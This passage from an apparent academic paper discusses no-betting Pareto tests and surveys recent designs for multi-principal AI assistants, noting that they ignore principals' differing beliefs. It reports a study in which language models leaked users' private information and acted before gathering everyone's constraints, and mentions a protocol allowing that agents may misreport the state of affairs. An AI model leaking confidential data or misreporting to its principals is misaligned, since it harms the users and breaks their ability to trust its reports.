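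Tighter limits make a deal less attractive at the start. Alice and Bob would refuse the half-stake bet if each could get 25 alone. A complete ban may also exclude deals that aren't just bets. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the no-betting test may be too narrow for non-Bayesians who don't assign a single probability to each event. Most governments may fit that description.

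### Beliefs in recent designs

Language-model assistants usually serve a single user, as *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) notes. Recent work on AI with several principals mostly treats their differences as ones of preference or authority. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives each user a utility function, a level of authority and private information. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the utilities, subject to rules about whose requests take precedence and who may see what. Someone outside the system sets the weights, and the users have no separate probabilities. This is close to Harsanyi's scheme, with added rules.

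Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models on handling conflicting instructions, controlling access to confidential data and scheduling meetings. The models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users disagreed, and they leaked more private information as conversations went on. Some also chose a meeting time before they had everyone's constraints. An agent that likewise acted before it had everyone's beliefs would rely on what it assumed a silent principal thought, which could be worse than relying on an outdated report.

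Other designs also leave out the principals' beliefs. *Harness-MU* (2026) gives each user an unchangeable profile with a level of authority. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys methods for combining different people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) considers change over time, but its subject is how interaction with AI changes what people want. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for agents that answer to different principals, comes closer to the problem of honest reporting. It allows for the possibility that an agent may have reasons to misreport the state of affairs, and disputes can go to the principals, a policy agreed in advance or an arbiter.

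*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models agents that can hold different subjective probabilities and whose private information can change over time. They can report confidentially to a central mechanism that sends each of them private recommendations. However, these agents are AI systems that a designer wants to steer, while the principals of a shared AI have to agree on the design themselves. The solution is also an equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is best given its own beliefs and the others' strategies, so agents can disagree about the world but must correctly anticipate how the others will behave.
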